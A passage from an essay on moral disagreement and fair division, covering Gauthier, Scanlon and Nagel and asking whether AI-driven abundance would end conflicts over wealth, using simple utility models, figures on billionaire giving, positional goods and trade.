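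Gauthier saw that this would justify very little if people could start from whatever they had seized. He therefore added a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off. This excludes Boris's threat but lets him keep an honest booking. Gauthier argued that self-interested people have reason to accept the condition, even though it looks like a moral rule. In his example, masters free their slaves in exchange for a promise of continued service. Once freed, the former slaves see no reason to keep the promise, because only the masters' earlier force had made it seem a good deal.

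The story shows why a bargain based on force may not last once the force is gone. Such a bargain gives the masters no reason to take off the chains, and if they can keep them on with little effort, they may do better without any bargain. Theories that base justice on mutual advantage therefore usually assume that people have roughly equal power. *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice* (Andreou 2017) adds to the objections to these theories. A familiar objection is that they leave out those who have nothing to offer, such as animals and people too disabled to contribute, and Gauthier accepted that they fell outside such a morality. Estlund points out that even if people only ever develop rules that benefit everyone, it doesn't follow that only such rules are just.

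Gauthier also argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps fair bargains with others who will do the same, as long as people can tell to some extent who those others are. If he is right, bargaining could explain both what people get and why they comply. But Agnes might accept all of this and still think she deserves more than three hours because she was in no state to book any.

### If the ethics is complete

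Someone might object that Agnes and Boris don't really share an ethics. They agree that people matter equally, but they haven't agreed on how to divide treatment or what a booking entitles someone to. These are moral questions, so an ethics that leaves them open is incomplete. On this view, a complete ethics would fix the shares, leaving only the question of whether people complied.

Utilitarianism comes close to fixing them. If Agnes and Boris are both convinced utilitarians, they agree that he should have all twelve hours. Agnes may badly want some treatment, but by her own ethics she has no case for it. If the physiotherapist came to her room by mistake, that ethics would require her to send the physiotherapist to Boris, and her response would show how strongly it motivated her.

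This is a good reply to anyone who treats every quarrel over shares as a clash of interests, since many such quarrels would end if people agreed more fully about ethics. But an ethics can offer guidance for every situation without determining anyone's share. Under universal egoism, Agnes and Boris each ought to try for all twelve hours, and no division is the right one. Even utilitarians have no reason to prefer Mia to Tom if saving either would do equal good. So completeness guarantees definite shares only if the ethics includes a common standard for dividing things and a way to break ties.

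### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a standard that takes each person's interests seriously and still aims at agreement. An act is wrong, he held, if someone looking for principles that everyone could live by could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People may object to a principle because of what it would do to them, but they can't add their small objections together to outweigh one person's serious one. In Scanlon's example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and receives painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon concluded that he should be freed, no matter how many people are watching.

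The test is easy to apply to the hospital case. Ruth can reject a principle that gives the dose to Tom without a draw, and Daniel can reject one that gives it to Mia without a draw. Neither can reasonably reject the draw, because every alternative that saves a child would give one of them a stronger complaint.

Scanlon's test is less decisive for the twelve hours. Agnes can probably reject the largest total, which leaves her with nothing when she could have had a benefit of 6 or 8. The test does not clearly settle the choice between equal hours and equal benefit. Boris would lose 4 points of mobility if they moved from equal hours to equal benefit, and Agnes would lose 2 if they moved the other way. His loss is larger, but it would only bring him level with her, while hers would leave her worse off than him. Whose objection is stronger depends on how much it matters to be the worse-off person,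 and two people can accept the test but disagree about that.

In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Thomas Nagel accepted that legitimate arrangements are ones nobody could reasonably reject. He also thought that everyone sees the world both impartially and from their own position, and that it is reasonable to give some extra weight to your own life. When people start from very unequal positions, every possible arrangement may therefore be one that somebody could reasonably reject.

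Suppose Greta's family has 90 units of wealth and Hugo's equally large family has 10. They share an ethics with two principles: nobody has to accept a life on less than 40 units if others have plenty, and nobody has to accept a sudden loss of more than 20. Hugo can reasonably reject any transfer below 30, and Greta can reasonably reject any transfer above 20, so every transfer is too small for him or too large for her. They agree about both principles and the facts, and each can see that the other is being reasonable.

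Scanlon's way of comparing objections suggests a reply, since whether Greta can reasonably reject a transfer depends on how her objection compares with the objections to the alternatives. A transfer of 25 exceeds her limit by 5 and leaves Hugo 5 short of his. Any other transfer would miss one person's limit by more. If we may compare their objections by these amounts, neither can reasonably reject 25, and there is a solution after all.

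Nagel's position depends on denying that the comparison always settles the matter. A sacrifice may be more than anyone can reasonably require of Greta, even if sparing her leaves Hugo with an equally good complaint. He may then reasonably press for more and she may reasonably resist, and their shared ethics gives neither a reason to stop. Nagel hoped that better institutions could keep people from ending up so far apart. If Greta had grown up in a country where no family had more than 60 units, Hugo could have reached 40 without asking her to give up more than 20.

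## Would great abundance remove the conflict?

Greta and Hugo would have nothing to argue about if both their families became four times as rich. Hugo's family would then have 40 units, the most he can demand under the ethics they share, and Greta could keep everything she had. Ruth and Daniel would likewise have nothing to argue about if there were a second dose of the drug. Hume thought people would have no use for rules about property in a world of plenty, and advanced AI might bring such a world closer. Forethought expects that the people who decide how society goes could become millions or even billions of times richer than we are.

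### Once people have enough

Ten times as much money would change a poor family's life, but a billionaire can spend ten times as much on dinner without enjoying it much more. Concern for other people need not diminish like this. Someone who wants children not to die of malaria has as much reason to save the thousandth child as the first. So even a slightly generous person should end up spending nearly all their money on others if they become rich enough.

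Suppose Vera has wealth R, spends c of it on herself, and spends the rest on other people. If each unit spent on others is worth w to her, she will choose c to maximise

ln(c) + w(R − c).

One more unit for herself adds about 1/c, while one more unit for others always adds w. She therefore spends on herself until 1/c falls to w, which happens when c = 1/w. If w is 0.01, she wants 100 units for herself. With 50 units she keeps everything, and with 1,000 or a million she keeps 100 and gives away the rest. Her cousin cares a hundredth as much about others and wants 10,000 units for himself, but he too would give away 99% of a million. Anyone whose w is above zero gives something away once they have more than 1/w units, so only someone whose w is zero would never give.

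This is encouraging for people who share an ethics. Suppose Ann and Bill both have a w of 0.01, agree about how best to help others, and own half a million units each. Each keeps 100 units, and they want the other 999,800 spent in the same way. Their personal wants still differ, but they take up only one five-thousandth of the pair's combined wealth.

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, argued in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) that whoever builds a very powerful AI should not lock in their own moral opinions. One reader objected that people's values would not all converge after reflection. Another commenter replied that people's "amoral" preferences tend to be about how their own lives go, not how matter is distributed across the universe. The universe has enough resources for people who want different lives to each have one, even if nobody is generous. On this view,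 people need to agree about slavery but not about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, and the commenter expected a lot of convergence about slavery.

The commenter is right about many wants, including Ruth's wish for Mia to be healthy. But a want about one's own life can also depend on other people's lives. For example, a man who longs to be the best violinist in the world can get his wish only if every other violinist is worse.

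### Selfish wants that don't fade

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of the optimistic argument. They expect that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to whichever wants weaken most slowly as they are met. But these wants may be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies or keep building shrines to their own image.

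Suppose Vera can now buy extra years of life, and each unit she spends on them is worth 0.02 to her. A unit for others is still worth 0.01. With 1,000 units, she spends 50 on ordinary comforts and 950 on living longer. With a million, she spends 999,950 on living longer and still gives nothing to others. If a unit of extra life were worth 0.009 to her, she would give away 900 of her 1,000 units, as before. Whether she gives this much or nothing depends on whether she values a unit of extra life more than a unit for others, and getting richer doesn't change that.

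A want can also be unselfish without being moral. Viktor might want as many temples to his god as possible, on as many planets as possible, even if nobody visits them. He would gladly live in one room to pay for more temples. The optimistic argument correctly predicts that he will spend almost nothing on himself, but he won't spend the money on other people either. If a rival wants the same for a different god, their conflict will grow as they get richer, because each will have more to spend on it.

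Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether altruists might come to own most of the world's wealth because they are patient. People who want to help future generations have a reason to save. Suppose two people each invest 100 units at 5% a year. If one spends her returns and the other reinvests his, after a century she will still have 100 units and he will have about 13,000. But a selfish person who wants to live for 10,000 years also has a reason to save. And people may divide up the future long before the altruists' savings have grown.

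### What billionaires give

How much billionaires give away is some evidence of how wealth affects generosity. According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion. With a 5% return after inflation, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that.

The $50 billion is an estimate. Forethought explains in a note that people with at least $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022 and that billionaires own about a quarter of this group's wealth, so billionaires gave $40–50 billion if they gave in proportion to their wealth. The $190 billion comes from *Ultra High Net Worth Philanthropy 2024* (2024), a report by Altrata, a company that sells data on rich people. Altrata also estimated that billionaires accounted for 8% of all giving by individuals, and everyone with at least $30 million for almost 38%.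 This puts billionaires' giving at about $40 billion, which means they gave a slightly smaller share of their wealth than other very rich people did. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the optimistic argument were right. But the difference is small, and Altrata's figures rely partly on its own models.

The estimate also compares giving in 2022 with wealth in 2025. Using a more recent total for billionaires' wealth, about $15 trillion (Fortune, 2026), makes little difference. For the United States alone, Fortune (2025) counted 1,135 billionaires with $5.7 trillion between them, and The Independent (2026) reports that the top 50 philanthropists donated $22.4 billion in 2025. That total is a rough guide to billionaires' giving, because some big donors aren't billionaires and most billionaires aren't among the top 50. The list also leaves out MacKenzie Scott (Fortune, 2026). Another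 Fortune article (2026) says she gave $19.2 billion in 2025, but this figure is uncertain.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly giving | Wealth | 5% return | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $50 billion | $16 trillion | $800 billion | 6% |
| Altrata's 8%, with newer wealth | $40 billion | $15 trillion | $750 billion | 5% |
| 50 biggest US donors | $22.4 billion | $5.7 trillion | $285 billion | 8% |
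| The same donors plus Scott | $41.6 billion | $5.7 trillion | $285 billion | 15% |

So 6% is a reasonable estimate, although a single donor could nearly double the American figure. The estimate is less clear as a measure of generosity, because it is a share of what billionaires could earn, most of which they reinvest. Forethought guesses that giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. They could also give away their savings later, and many have signed the Giving Pledge, a public commitment to give away at least half of one's wealth. But Fortune (2025) reports that of the 22 American signers who had died, only eight had met the pledge before their deaths. Graphic Online, reprinting Forbes, puts the lifetime giving of America's richest people at only 4.6% of their wealth, and says that 40% of them have given away less than 1%.

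If most people were like Vera, generosity would rise much more steeply with wealth. The average American billionaire has about $5 billion, some 70,000 times the median wealth of an American adult, which is $69,000 according to Fortune (2026). Over that range, someone like Vera would go from giving nothing to giving nearly everything. Americans as a whole gave 1.22% of their income in 2021, according to the same article. That isn't strictly comparable with the 6%, but the gap between the two percentages is tiny compared with the gap in wealth.

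A different formula fits these figures better. Suppose each extra unit given away also matters less to a person than the last, so that she maximises ln(c) + 0.25 ln(R − c). She then gives away a fifth of her wealth whether she has 50 units or a million. This may describe many kinds of generosity fairly well. A woman who wants nobody in her town to go hungry may have no particular use for another million once everyone has enough to eat.

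Billionaires may also be unusual. Someone who wanted only a comfortable life would probably have stopped working at $10 million, so those who reach a billion may be people whose wants fade slowly as they get richer. Some also doubt that large-scale giving works well. Fortune counts Elon Musk, whose wealth passed $1 trillion in 2026, among the sceptics. Good AI advisers might remove that doubt. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 6% as weak evidence, and still expect people to spend a larger share of their resources altruistically in the future.

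### Things nobody can make more of

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that economic growth could never give everyone what the rich have, because the supply of some goods hardly grows. He called these positional goods but never clearly defined them. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his idea as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some time, unless quality falls. The limit may be physical, as with Rembrandt's paintings, or social. For example, a status symbol stops conferring status when everyone has one, and an undiscovered tourist destination loses its appeal when many people visit.

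Who gets a positional good usually depends on people's relative wealth. If ten families want the only two houses on a bay, the two that can pay most will get them. If all ten become a thousand times richer, the same two can still outbid the others, and will probably pay far more for the houses. Hirsch thought such competition was often wasteful. For instance, when more people want the same leadership jobs, they all spend longer in education, but the number of jobs stays the same.

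Some of Hirsch's readers thought he took this too far. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, calls his conclusions needlessly gloomy, and Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejects the idea that growth only pushes up the prices of scarce positional goods. They have a point, since a vaccine protects you just as well when your neighbours have had it too. Technology can also increase the supply of some goods that Hirsch treated as scarce. Tyssedal mentions new roads and restored wilderness. A rich enough civilisation could presumably also make many quiet beaches, though it could not make another beach where your grandparents met.

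Rank is the clearest example of a good whose supply nobody can increase. The economist Robert Frank, whom Tyssedal quotes, wrote that the highest places in any ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". If Ann has more money than Bill, she will still have more after both their fortunes double. In any group, at most one person can have more than everyone else.

People don't necessarily care less about coming first as they get richer. Suppose two sculptors each have R units to spend on themselves, and each would enjoy being more famous than the other as much as doubling their own budget. Each would then give up as much as half of R to win, whether R is 100 or a million. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine such rivals competing to have the most galaxy-scale art installations.

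Vera would spend much less on such a contest. Doubling her spending on herself is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, and each unit she gives to others is worth 0.01. So she would pay at most 69 units for first place, however rich she was. A wish to come first therefore needn't take much away from charity. But if Vera's rival felt the same way, one of them would still have to lose.

Power over other people is scarce for a similar reason. Two people can't both have the final say on the same decision, and if everyone in an office wants to give orders, somebody has to take them. Machines could take the orders instead, but that wouldn't satisfy a manager who wants people to obey him. If the machines had feelings, their interests might conflict with his too.

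### What trade can do

Some wants would still conflict under great abundance, but people can often deal with this by trading. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. Similarly, if Farah were rich enough, she could help the hens near her town by paying the shops to sell free-range eggs at the same price as eggs from caged hens, and her neighbours would have no reason to object.

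Trade works best when people value different things. Suppose one group wants only to live well in our own galaxy, and another wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If they split each of 100 galaxies equally, the first group gets half of the only galaxy it cares about, and the second gets the equivalent of 50. If the first group then trades its share of the other 99 galaxies for the second group's share of ours, it has everything it wanted, and the second group has 99 galaxies instead of 50. Some groups could also use the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very happy and very wise.

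Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI could make such deals much easier, because superintelligent negotiators could look for them tirelessly and write unbreakable contracts. But trade achieves little if both groups want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, since every galaxy one group gets is unavailable to the other. Being similar can even make a deal harder. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Some people value each extra galaxy as much as the last, and Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among them as among people in general. Even so, if one person in 1,000 were an altruist, only about one in 100 of the people competing for the distant galaxies would be.

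People also need something to trade with. Fortune reports that 29 people hold 27% of all billionaires' wealth. If the wealth that AI creates were similarly concentrated, its owners could trade with each other, but everyone else would have little to offer. Forethought adds that when only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view and can bargain for it.

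Forethought points out that the same bargaining method could give very different results before and after people become rich. A woman who can barely pay her rent might gladly give up a claim to distant galaxies for a good house. Once she has a good house, more galaxies may be the only thing she still wants, and she will ask a much higher price for her claim. An early deal might satisfy more people, though the woman might later feel she had sold it for too little.

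Wealth would also make it easier to carry out threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Even if he complies and she leaves the animals alone, he has lost resources he could have used to help them. The people who care most about others may be the easiest to exploit and the least willing to make threats.

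Trade often fails when two people want the same unique thing. Forethought describes a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them, because most collectors would rather have his money. But suppose a second collector, equally rich, owns the last coin and also wants the complete set. If each has wealth R and values having the coin as much as doubling their wealth, she will sell only for R or more, and he will pay no more than half of R. They can't make a deal whether they have a thousand pounds each or a trillion, because greater wealth reduces the value of each pound equally for both of them.

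They could make a deal if she cared much less about the coin than he did. If the coin were worth only a tenth more wealth to her, she would sell it for a tenth of R. Or, if she were as generous as Vera, she might sell it and give the money away. Otherwise they could take turns or draw lots, but each would still rather have the coin permanently.

Another person's love is harder still to trade, because buying it changes what it is. Suppose Leo and Sam both love Priya, and Priya loves Leo. Sam could pay Leo to leave, but Priya still wouldn't love Sam. He could pay her to act as if she loved him, but he wants her to actually love him. In a very advanced civilisation he might ask for a copy of her, but an exact copy would love Leo, just as she does.
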